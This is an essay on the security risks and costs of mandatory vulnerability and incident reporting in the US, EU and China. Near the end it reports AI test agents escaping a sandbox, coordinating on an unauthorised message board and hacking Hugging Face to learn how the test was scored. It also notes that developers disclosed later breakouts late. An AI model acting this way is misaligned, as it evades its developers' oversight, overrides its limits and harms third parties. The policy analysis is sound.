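These cases support the experts' claim that well-resourced organisations lose such data. They are weaker evidence that great harm follows, since only Mozilla's breach led to a confirmed attack. But such attacks are hard to trace, as Microsoft's former employees said, and four cases are too few to give a rate. The two stores that certainly held unfixed software flaws both belonged to private companies, which had to keep lists of flaws to fix them. No reporting law created those lists, though such a law can create more copies of them.

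All four cases also predate cheap AI-built exploits or only just overlap with them. In 2013, a thief with a thousand bug reports needed skilled people to turn each one into an attack and would probably have used only a handful, whereas a thief today could give the whole list to a model. But the same models also make stolen reports less necessary, because they can find bugs cheaply. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost less than $1,000 per finding. Stealing a report on popular open-source software might therefore save an attacker only a little money. It would probably save more with an industrial controller, because the code is secret and an attacker may have to buy the hardware to test an attack.

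### Gold Eagle

The largest new official store in the United States is Gold Eagle, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that the Treasury Department runs with CISA and the Department of War (the Pentagon). Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, required the Treasury to form the clearinghouse within 30 days. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and CISA, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) by the law firm K&L Gates. The clearinghouse opened on 14 July. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not require companies to report anything. The White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle uses the government's "existing authorities and resources".

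Gold Eagle exists because AI models now produce more vulnerability reports than people can read. Its software takes in reports of flaws found by AI, checks whether they are real and removes duplicates. It then sends selected reports to the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), an older platform that belongs to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). This team at Carnegie Mellon University has connected people who find flaws with software makers since 1988. The team used email until VINCE replaced it in 2020, and CISA already relied on VINCE for its own disclosure programme. Officials told reporters that engineers from industry and government would decide which flaws mattered most and help to fix them. They also planned to search for new flaws with closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

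So there are at least two places to attack. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, asks in *Gold Eagle*, a post on the site of her company, Luta Security, "Why hack a thousand organizations when you can hit one bug jackpot?" At launch, the clearinghouse was receiving vulnerabilities while its administrators were still building a way to distribute them without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Older versions of VINCE also did not properly check the sender's address on emails before using it to create or update tickets automatically, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-8142*. Forging a ticket is much less serious than copying the database, and OffSeq knew of no attacks that used the flaw.

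Staffing also affects the risk, because someone could steal reports while they wait in a queue. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC "is not currently funded with enough analysts" for a programme of this size, and that without more money reports could wait for weeks or months. If the average wait grew from one month to three, the store would hold three times as many unfixed flaws at any moment. Automation may shorten the queue at the start, but Moussouris argues that people still do most of the checking and fixing. Her example is Anthropic's list, on which makers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 confirmed bugs. Anthropic therefore knew of about 1,500 confirmed, unpatched flaws before Gold Eagle had published anything.

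Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, thinks the government should not have built the clearinghouse. He told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already doing a great job. He also said Congress had given the government's part of the work to CISA before the administration cut the agency's staff and froze many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. He would rehire the staff and rebuild the partnerships. Moussouris adds that disclosure depends on trust, which researchers have built with CERT/CC and CISA over decades and do not have with the Treasury. The government chose the Treasury partly because large banks were among the first users of Mythos, but that does little for a rural water utility. Gold Eagle also overlaps with three industry projects that opened at about the same time, Akrites, Athena and Lightwell, so reports of the same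 flaw might end up in several stores.

The best argument for Gold Eagle is that it could help operators respond after someone finds a flaw. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* cites the 2021 flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into many commercial products. Many companies did not know they were using it, and CISA and industry took months to find and fix the affected software. A single body that knows which products share a component could warn all their owners at once. The government also knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so it can say which patches are urgent, and it can suggest other protections to plants that cannot patch. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that this would help local governments and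 other small operators most. Even Moussouris thinks a clearinghouse that removed false and duplicate reports would be valuable if the government ran it well, though she doubts that one office can rank patches correctly for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency at the same time.

Gold Eagle can provide much of that benefit without a large store of unfixed flaws. A plant needs to know which patch to install or which machine to disconnect, and Gold Eagle can tell it once a fix or workaround exists. The risk comes mainly from the earlier stage, when the clearinghouse collects and checks reports. Cybersecurity Dive's experts were most doubtful about the value of that stage, because companies have become better at checking AI findings themselves and researchers outside the programme will keep scanning independently. If they are right, Gold Eagle could keep a smaller store with little loss of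 benefit.

Shane Barney, the security chief at Keeper Security, told GovCIO Media & Research that unclear legal protection could make companies reluctant to report flaws, especially those with no fix. The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some lawsuits and exempts what they share from public-records requests. Without such an exemption, someone might try to get a list of unfixed flaws through a records request. K&L Gates warns that companies should not assume the law covers a report sent through a university's platform. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, suggests that contracts could fill any gaps.

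The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap bill moved the date to 11 December, Defense One reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) when the House approved it. A White House official had told The Record that without renewal the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged". During a brief lapse in 2025, some organisations stopped sharing until the law's protections returned, according to a security executive quoted by Alger (2026) in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*. If firms don't trust the clearinghouse enough to share reports with it, it would be a less attractive target but would also warn fewer plants.

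The programme has shown few results so far. The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities, but did not say how many. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive said it was still unclear how much value the programme would create. Moussouris had urged the government to measure patching times before and after the launch, since otherwise nobody would know whether the programme had helped. No breach of the clearinghouse is publicly known.

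### How the EU limits the number of copies

The EU instead makes reports compulsory and regulates who sees them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets out when the national CSIRT that first receives a manufacturer's report may delay sending it to CSIRTs in other countries. The three grounds for delay concern the report itself, the CSIRT due to receive it, and the platform that carries it.

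A CSIRT may hold back a report, or part of one, if spreading it would do more harm than good and the usual labels restricting who may share it would not be enough. One of four further conditions must also hold:

- The manufacturer expects to offer a fix or other protection within 72 hours. If it misses that deadline, the CSIRT has to send the report on.
- The report contains enough to build an exploit.
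- The CSIRT can share enough for the other teams to protect their countries without the full report.
- The CSIRT is acting as a go-between in a coordinated disclosure that is still under way.

It may also withhold reports from a particular team that has suffered a breach or cannot keep information confidential, for example because of outdated software or too few staff. If an incident casts doubt on the security of the shared platform, it may stop sending reports that way until ENISA declares the platform safe again. The regulation does not require these delays.

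In the earlier example, if every receiving CSIRT held back its reports, only the manufacturer, that CSIRT and ENISA would have copies, and the expected number of leaks would fall from about 430 to about 59. The chance of losing everything at once would remain, because none of the three grounds allows a CSIRT to delay ENISA's copy. Only in particularly exceptional circumstances can a manufacturer ask for limits on its 72-hour report, for instance because spreading it would create an imminent and serious risk. ENISA then learns that a report exists and receives general information about the product and the exploit.

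The safeguards have other weak points. The regulation does not let a manufacturer bypass its home CSIRT, even if that team's security is poor. Other CSIRTs can stop sharing reports with a compromised CSIRT only if they know about the breach, and Mozilla did not notice its intruder for at least a year.

The exploit condition may also be out of date. The Commission adopted the regulation in December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The regulation describes reports that would let even unskilled people build an exploit without further research as "rare cases". With a strong model, unskilled people might be able to do this from far more reports, even some that give only the general nature of a flaw. CSIRTs could then justify withholding a large share of the reports they receive. That would protect the store, but a German pump maker's report might reach the Polish authorities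 only after the fix, and Polish utilities would lose the early warning that was supposed to justify collecting the report.

The platform has been running since 11 September 2026. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) says that users need more than a password to log in and that the CSIRT checks whether each user represents the manufacturer. Users can file up to 20 reports before that check is complete, so false reports are possible. The platform doesn't yet accept voluntary reports, which for now excludes flaws that AI models have found before any attacker. No breach of the platform is publicly known, but it has been open for less than three months. The regulation relies on ENISA to tell the CSIRTs, not the public, about a security incident on the platform, and Microsoft's breach took more than four years to become public.

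## Could governments use reported vulnerabilities to attack?

An agency that stores vulnerability reports can read them without breaking in, as a thief would have to. Many governments employ hackers, who could use an unfixed flaw in a pump controller as readily as a criminal could. The experts' letter of 2023 raised this worry about the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and the same worry applies to any law that gives a state reports of unfixed flaws.

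The conflict of interest arises because friends and rivals buy the same products. If American intelligence officers learn of a flaw in a controller that runs waterworks both at home and in a hostile country, they can tell the maker, which protects both countries, or stay silent and leave both exposed. Schneier's *Hacking Team, Computer Vulnerabilities, and the NSA* argues that the two options are mutually exclusive and that defence matters more. Fortune (2016) reported the counterargument that governments have to keep some flaws secret because strong encryption leaves spies and police no other way to reach their targets.

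### How the United States decides whether to keep a flaw

American agencies have used flaws offensively since at least the 1990s, but until 2010 they had no common procedure for weighing attack against defence, according to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. The procedure they adopted is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The White House published the current charter in November 2017, amid concern about stolen government hacking tools, The Washington Times (2017) reported. It works like this:

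1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, not yet publicly known, sends it to a secretariat with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also protects military networks, runs the secretariat.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. Those with an interest have five business days to agree or object.
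3. If the agencies can't settle a disagreement, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

The board includes the Departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Commerce, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, along with the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The departments responsible for hospitals and water systems have no permanent seat, though other agencies can take part under the charter when a flaw concerns them.

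Board members consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, and how likely an adversary is to find the same flaw. They weigh this against the flaw's value for spying or police work, and against the harm to relations with companies and allies if they learned the government had kept the flaw secret. They also ask how likely users are to install a fix. This could weaken the case for disclosing flaws that affect infrastructure, because a plant that patches twice a year gains less from prompt disclosure than an office does.

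The main exception is for agreements with outsiders. A company that sells the government a hacking tool can forbid the government to reveal the flaw that the tool exploits. In 2016, the FBI paid for a way into a dead gunman's iPhone and then said it knew too little about the flaw to submit it for review.

In 2015, the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. A former White House official said it would be reasonable to assume that the agency had already used many of the disclosed flaws to gather intelligence (Reuters, republished by Lincoln Daily News). One clearly valuable disclosure came in January 2020, when the NSA publicly reported a Windows 10 flaw that would have let attackers disguise malicious software as legitimate code. *A role for the vulnerabilities equities process in securing software supply chains* (Loomis and Scott, 2021)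 describes this step as unusual. The first official count, released in 2025, showed that agencies had disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, but not how many they had kept. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Kenway and Garcia, 2021) criticises the review process for lacking accountability and transparency.

### Reported flaws mostly bypass the board

The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015) shows that the first version of the policy, dated 2010, expressly covered flaws "disclosed to the USG by the private sector", including flaws in industrial control products. But the process applies only to flaws that are not publicly known, and the charter treats a flaw as publicly known once the product's maker is aware of it. A maker's report on its own product therefore doesn't go to the board. An AI company's report about someone else's product would qualify only if the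 government received it before the maker did. The process applies whether a person or a model found the flaw, so the NSA has to submit any new zero-day it finds by running a model.

The exclusion makes sense for a process that decides whether to tell the maker about a flaw, but it leaves the board no say over how agencies use a reported flaw before the maker fixes it. The charter does not stop an agency from using such a flaw to attack foreign plants.

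### What the NSA's stolen tools did

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The first batch exploited a zero-day in Cisco firewalls. Fortune reported that the leak revived the argument over disclosure. In April 2017, the group released EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows file sharing that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, apparently after a warning from the agency, but many organisations had not installed it.

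WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to spread by itself, struck on 12 May. In England, it disrupted at least 80 of 236 hospital trusts. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and patients in five areas had to travel further for emergency care. The UK government later put the cost at £92 million. The US and UK governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

NotPetya followed in June. According to the ACLU, it combined EternalBlue with a second NSA exploit and hit critical infrastructure in Ukraine, then infected hospitals, power companies, shipping companies and banks abroad. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and put its losses at up to $300 million. The White House blamed the Russian military and estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

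The NSA's silence caused only part of this damage. A patch existed before both attacks, and NotPetya could also spread using passwords it stole from infected machines, so it would have done harm without the NSA's exploits. But if the agency had told Microsoft five years earlier, far fewer machines would still have had the flaw in 2017. Nobody had reported the flaw to the NSA, so the attacks are evidence about the danger of keeping flaws secret, and only indirect evidence about reporting laws. A law that supplied an intelligence agency with more flaws would increase the number it could keep secret and the number that could leak.

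### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, China has required companies doing business there to report a vulnerability in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering it. According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, the duty also covers products that the companies use. Researchers may not publish a vulnerability before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not publish code that shows how to exploit it.

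The government seems to take the duty seriously. In late 2021, an Alibaba researcher privately told the Apache Software Foundation about the flaw in Log4j. According to the Atlantic Council, the ministry then suspended Alibaba's cloud company from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. Duo reported that the US Cyber Safety Review Board feared the sanction would discourage researchers from telling software makers about flaws.

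Cary and Del Rosso traced where the reports go. The ministry must share them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national response team. CNCERT/CC runs an older database whose partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Another partner is Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hack of the American insurer Anthem. People who work on offensive hacking can therefore probably read the reports, but these links don't show that anyone has built an attack from one.

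The study's most relevant evidence for infrastructure is a drop in published flaws in industrial control systems. CNCERT/CC's database published a few hundred each year from 2018 to 2020, and only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso suggest that the database was probably waiting for patches, but they also argue that if the ministry were telling makers about the flaws, the entries would have appeared once the makers fixed them. One foreign manufacturer said that it submitted its own flaws to the ministry, received no reports in return, and heard much less from Chinese researchers than before. This is only one company's account, and researchers may have stopped reporting. Whether the ministry kept reports to itself or researchers stopped making them, foreign plants would lose warnings they used to get, even if no Chinese agency attacked anyone.

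China's intelligence service was also collecting flaws well before 2021. Recorded Future's *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* presented evidence in 2017 that the service probably assessed serious flaws for its own use before a national database published them. The database's operators then backdated at least 267 entries, according to iTnews' *China delayed flaw notification to exploit them*. Lawfare reported that employees of the hacking contractor i-SOON believed security agencies passed exploits from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, to contractors.

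The best-known claim about the rule's effects comes from Microsoft. Its 2022 *Digital Defense Report*, quoted by SecurityWeek, said that greater use of zero-days by China-based attackers "likely reflects" the first full year of the reporting requirement. It also said that the rule "might enable" officials to stockpile reported flaws, though many retellings make this claim sound more certain. The Record lists the flaws that Microsoft cited as examples of Chinese state hacking, including one in SolarWinds software, two in Zoho products and one in Microsoft Exchange. Attackers were already using the SolarWinds flaw in July 2021, two months before the rule took effect. The Exchange flaw fits the claim better because contestants demonstrated it at the Tianfu Cup that October, after the rule took effect, but officials could have learned of it from the contest rather than from a mandatory report.

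Later figures are inconclusive. Google linked at least ten zero-days to Chinese espionage groups in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, Cybersecurity Dive reported. However, Chinese groups had used more zero-days than any other state's hackers for nearly a decade, according to SecurityWeek, so their lead began before the rule. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 exploited zero-days in total in 2025, only 42 of which Google could attribute to anyone. Cary and Del Rosso caution that Microsoft's claim rests on less than a year of data, too little to establish a trend. There is strong evidence that Chinese intelligence can obtain reports, but no attack has been publicly traced to a report that the law required.

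### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

A government can also learn about unfixed flaws through the warnings a software company gives to security companies. Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program has given security companies advance notice of flaws so that their products can block attacks as soon as a patch appears. Most partners get 24 hours' notice. The Wire China (2025) reports that a smaller, vetted group can get up to two weeks, while Cyber Security News, citing Bloomberg, reports up to five days.

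Microsoft notified partners of critical flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July 2025, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025). The first known attacks began on 7 July. Microsoft released a patch the next day, but attackers got around it and the company had to issue another, ProPublica reported. Microsoft blamed three groups linked to China. One of them also used the flaws to install ransomware, Microsoft (2025) said, so an unpatched hospital risked extortion as well as spying.

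Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports and passes them to makers, thought a partner had probably leaked the details. The timing is consistent with a leak. At least a dozen Chinese companies were in the programme, and if one received the 24 June notice and the 48-hour rule applied to it, it would have had to tell the ministry by 26 June, 12 days before the patch. But a researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a contest in Berlin in May, so others knew a serious flaw existed and could have looked for it themselves. China denied involvement, and the public evidence does not identify a leaker.

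Microsoft said it would review the incident. By August, it had reportedly stopped giving working exploit code to companies in countries where they must report vulnerabilities to the government, and was giving them only written descriptions instead. Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, says the aim was to limit leaks while keeping the programme useful to defenders. A strong AI model can do more with a written description than most attackers could in 2025, so this protection has probably weakened since. Adam Kozy, a consultant on Chinese cyber operations, told The Wire China that he would still keep Chinese partners in the programme because they show the United States what China can do. But he saw little sign that anyone had investigated which partners were behaving responsibly.

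### Does one country's mandate invite copies?

Microsoft called the Chinese rule the first of its kind in the world. Some critics of reporting duties fear that each new law makes it easier for other governments to demand the same information.

There is little evidence so far that other governments have copied China's reporting duty. The EU adopted a vulnerability-reporting duty three years after China, but limited it to flaws that attackers are already using. It also already had its own incident-reporting rules to use as a model. The United States has no general duty for makers to report flaws, and Gold Eagle is voluntary. Cary and Del Rosso considered whether companies that report to Beijing should also have to tell CISA, and called the idea "ultimately, useless". They argued that the US government has neither the authority nor the capacity to defend private networks, and that makers typically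 issued patches within nine days. The second reason is weaker for a water utility, which may need the warning for months after the patch appears.

A European reporting duty also gives China's government little information that it can't already demand. A company that sells the same controller in Germany and China has to report the controller's flaws to the Chinese ministry within 48 hours, regardless of European law. The stronger concern is that European officials who collect reports on unfixed flaws will find it harder to object when another government demands more detail, especially if European law doesn't forbid using those reports for attacks.

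### What a report adds when states can search for themselves

Governments can obtain flaws without waiting for reports. China's intelligence service requires 151 partner companies to supply them, and Cary and Del Rosso calculate that these companies employ at least 1,190 researchers and provide at least 1,955 flaws a year. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD showed that a model can find flaws cheaply. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Governments already use AI to find flaws in their own systems. The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) reports that AI models have identified 1,300 flaws across 18 British departments.

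Like a stolen report, a mandatory report probably gives a government little new information about widely used open-source software and more about an industrial controller. How much more depends partly on how often two searchers find the same flaw, and estimates of that vary widely. A report that someone is exploiting a flaw also contains information that a search of the code cannot provide. If an intelligence agency learned from it that defenders had noticed its operation, the agency could switch to another flaw before they identified it. Cary and Del Rosso raise this danger in arguing against a shared American database of vulnerabilities and intrusions.

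AI could eventually make reports more valuable to spies. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an argument by the cryptographer Matthew Green that companies could use AI to find and patch flaws before anyone exploits them, leaving governments with fewer to use. A state with few flaws of its own would have a stronger reason to exploit those it received in reports. For now, the supply is growing. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the large number of flaws found by AI requires changes to the American process for keeping them. Its review board normally meets once a month and probably could not examine thousands of flaws a year with any care.

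### Bans, civilian recipients and outside review

The simplest safeguard is a legal limit on what the government may do with a report. The Cyber Resilience Act lacks the ban on offensive use that the experts wanted. American law comes closer. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 and CIRCIA, the law on incident reports from infrastructure operators, both list the purposes for which federal agencies may use the information. These include protecting systems, preventing serious harm and prosecuting certain crimes, but not foreign espionage or attack. An agency might still argue that hacking an adversary protects American systems, so an explicit ban would be safer. The 2015 Act's limit also covers only information shared under that Act, which may not include every report to Gold Eagle. If Congress lets the Act expire, the limit will not cover new reports.

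A second safeguard is to send reports to a civilian body that does not carry out cyberattacks, such as CISA or ENISA. Each country chooses its own national team, and some governments put cyber defence inside an intelligence service. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. A civilian recipient helps only if the law also limits who it can share reports with. In China, reports go first to an industry ministry but still reach organisations with ties to intelligence.

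Outside review would make either rule easier to trust. In *Rules of the Road*, Franklin and Wilson (2017) called for Congress to put the American equities process into law. A bill to do so failed, and although a later law requires annual statistics, the process still rests on a policy that a president can change. In *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities*, Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson (2017) urged other countries to take up the issue too. Britain published an outline of its own process in 2018, and an independent commissioner oversees it. But both countries' processes were designed mainly for flaws that the state has found, and a reviewer who sees only decisions about those flaws would miss any misuse of mandatory reports.

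The NSA has several roles in American vulnerability sharing. It runs the secretariat of the equities process and, according to Luta Security, helped write recent guidance for organisations that accept reports from researchers. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told the Treasury to consult the NSA's director when forming the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. The director also decides which AI models are powerful enough for the order's voluntary early-access scheme. The NSA belongs to the Department of War, which helps run the clearinghouse. The order describes Gold Eagle's purpose as finding flaws and getting them fixed, but it has no clause against offensive use and does not specify whether NSA staff may read individual reports.

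## Do reporting duties hinder defenders, or does silence cost more?

Infrastructure operators complain mostly about the work of writing reports, rather than the risk that thieves and spies will misuse them. A utility's engineers may have to describe an attack to the government while they are still trying to stop it. Supporters of reporting duties reply that if a utility keeps quiet, the next one faces the same attack without warning.

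### The burden on operators

In March 2026, the US Congress's audit office, GAO, published *Cybersecurity Regulations*, for which it questioned seven people from seven infrastructure sectors, including energy and water. One asked, "Do I focus on compliance, or do I focus on securing my infrastructure?" Several said that small organisations may lack staff with the expertise to meet reporting requirements. At a small-town water utility, the same person probably has to fill in the form and get the intruder out. All seven came from industries that pay for compliance, so they had reason to stress the cost, and GAO acknowledged that the overall effect is hard to estimate.

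CISA estimated that its 2024 draft rule for CIRCIA, the incident-reporting law for infrastructure operators, would cost $2.6 billion over 11 years, with about $1.4 billion of that falling on industry. Industry's share averages about $400 a year for each of the roughly 316,000 organisations covered. That average is low, but the burden would be uneven. Most organisations would have nothing to report in a given year, while a hospital under attack would lose staff time when it could least spare it.

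Overlapping rules add to the work. GAO's July report, also titled *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), found 117 federal cybersecurity regulations. Of these, 48 require incident reports; they come from 27 agencies, and 15 of them apply to finance. At a later GAO panel, described in Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, financial firms listed the deadlines for a single incident: 72 hours for the credit union regulator, 24 to 72 hours for CISA under the draft, and four business days for the stock market regulator. Each agency has its own definition of a reportable incident. No one company is subject to all 48 regulations, though. Only two of the 19 that GAO assigned to energy require incident reports, and much of what an energy company must file comes from rules written for other sectors or for everyone.

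CIRCIA partly addresses duplicate reporting. An operator need not report to CISA if it has already sent substantially similar information to another federal agency, on a similar timetable, and that agency has agreed to share it. But the draft rule named no existing rule that would qualify. In September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Earlier efforts give some reason for doubt. The Department of Homeland Security made eight recommendations for streamlining incident reports in 2023, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity*, and CyberScoop reported that the government paused some of its work on conflicting rules after an executive order in March 2025.

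### What operators told CISA

CISA held four online town halls on the draft rule in June 2026. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that some speakers wanted the rule to cover fewer organisations and fewer incidents. Under the draft, an operator must report any incident that substantially compromises its data or systems, even if the affected computers are not used for anything critical. A water company might therefore have to report an attack that stopped only its billing. Several speakers warned that such reports would make the useful ones hard to find.

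CISA expected about 210,000 reports over the same 11 years, or more than 50 a day on average. In September it was still trying to fill hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). Software can sort the reports, but a person still has to decide whether to warn other plants.

Speakers also objected to the 72-hour deadline, because an operator may not know by then how the intruder got in. CISA replied that operators could send what they knew and add a supplemental report later. When speakers complained that CISA would be pooling details of networks, defences and unfixed vulnerabilities, it invited suggestions for a shorter list of report contents. It made no firm promises and kept asking critics for exact wording. The text was still not public when the final rule went to the White House in October, according to the law firm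 Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026).

### What silence costs

Before CIRCIA, the government mostly relied on victims to report attacks voluntarily. Congress passed the law after two attacks, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). In the first, discovered in 2020, Russian spies hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds and used it to enter federal agencies' networks. The second, a 2021 ransomware attack, led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline to the US East Coast.

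Nobody can count unreported attacks directly, but the FBI once got close. It spent seven months secretly inside the systems of Hive, a ransomware gang whose targets included hospitals, and could see who the victims were. In January 2023, Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that only about 20% of them had reported a problem to law enforcement. This figure covers only one gang, with victims in many countries, but few other figures are based on data from attackers.

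A legal duty does not guarantee many reports either. Ampyx Cyber notes that American electric companies filed 16 reports in the first four years of their current industry standard, and none described an incident that met the standard's main threshold. Attackers may seldom have got far, or the threshold may be so high that officials hear almost nothing about attempts that came close.

Voluntary reporting is weak because the victim does the work and others get most of the benefit. Suppose forty utilities use the same pump controller and an intruder has just broken into one of them. If each of the other 39 has a 5% chance of suffering the same attack, about two more attacks will follow on average. Suppose also that the first victim spends 30 staff hours on a report, and the resulting warning lets a quarter of the targeted utilities block the attack. The report then prevents half an attack on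 average, which is well worth 30 hours to the group, but the utility that spent them gains nothing. If the report sits unread at CISA for a month, it may not prevent any attacks.

The case for reporting duties therefore depends heavily on what the agency does with the reports. The reasoning behind them is strong, and the Hive figure shows that victims often stay silent. But there seems to be no published measurement, in the United States or elsewhere, of how many attacks mandatory reports have prevented, so the size of the benefit is still a guess. The burden is also uncertain, because the complaints come from panels and CISA's cost figure was a forecast. This evidence makes it easy to justify requiring a short warning, but not a long questionnaire in the first three days.

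### The Hugging Face breach

By contrast, the duties on AI developers require too little. Their first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It confined agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, to a closed test environment and turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, apparently without any human telling them to. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), Hugging Face said the intrusion reached a limited set of internal data and some service credentials.

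Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and blamed an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents were its own. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, whereas July's accounts had said they were after the answers. A report filed within 72 hours would have missed most of this, which supports the operators' complaint about early reports, but it could still have warned other companies that the agents might attack.

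Arnold and Llerena examined whether OpenAI had to report the breach under the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. The definition has four categories. The breach did not cause the serious harm that three of them require, so only the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer, could apply. That category has three elements, all of which must be present.

This condition requires the model to have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen information. But they may have just been using every available means to solve the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's discovery of the message board strengthens the case for deception, although agents can use a forbidden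 channel without concealing it.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena think this requirement is arguably met. The agents were in an evaluation, but it was designed to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment, and as far as they could tell, nobody had planned for an attack on a real company.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the incident show materially increased catastrophic risk, a term the laws reserve for mass casualties or enormous damage. The breach hurt nobody and did limited financial harm. Arnold and Llerena add that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the damage it could do, so greater ability alone proves little. They wrote before METR published. Seven hundred agents attacking a company together, with no human in charge, look more like the unsupervised cyberattack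 the laws describe, so a prosecutor could now make a stronger argument. Still, California said the breach fell short of its threshold.

The definition also requires a developer to decide whether a model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has grown before it knows whether to report, though those are questions an investigation would answer. Even if OpenAI had been obliged to report, California's short form would probably have revealed no more than the company's voluntary summary, which left unclear how secure the test environment had been, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar incidents had happened before. The Express Tribune later reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack. A duty to report near misses might have revealed this in time, if OpenAI knew about it.

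OpenAI and several other AI companies also went on to disclose more cases of agents breaking out, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). For AI developers, then, there is stronger evidence that companies stay silent than that reporting overburdens them.

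California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Whether existing law makes an AI company liable for a hack by its own agents is unclear, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The lawsuit may make companies more careful about testing, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to say less about the next breach. OpenAI had little choice but to disclose the attack because Hugging Face had already gone public, but a company could more easily keep quiet if its agents broke out and no victim noticed.

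### Protection for those who share

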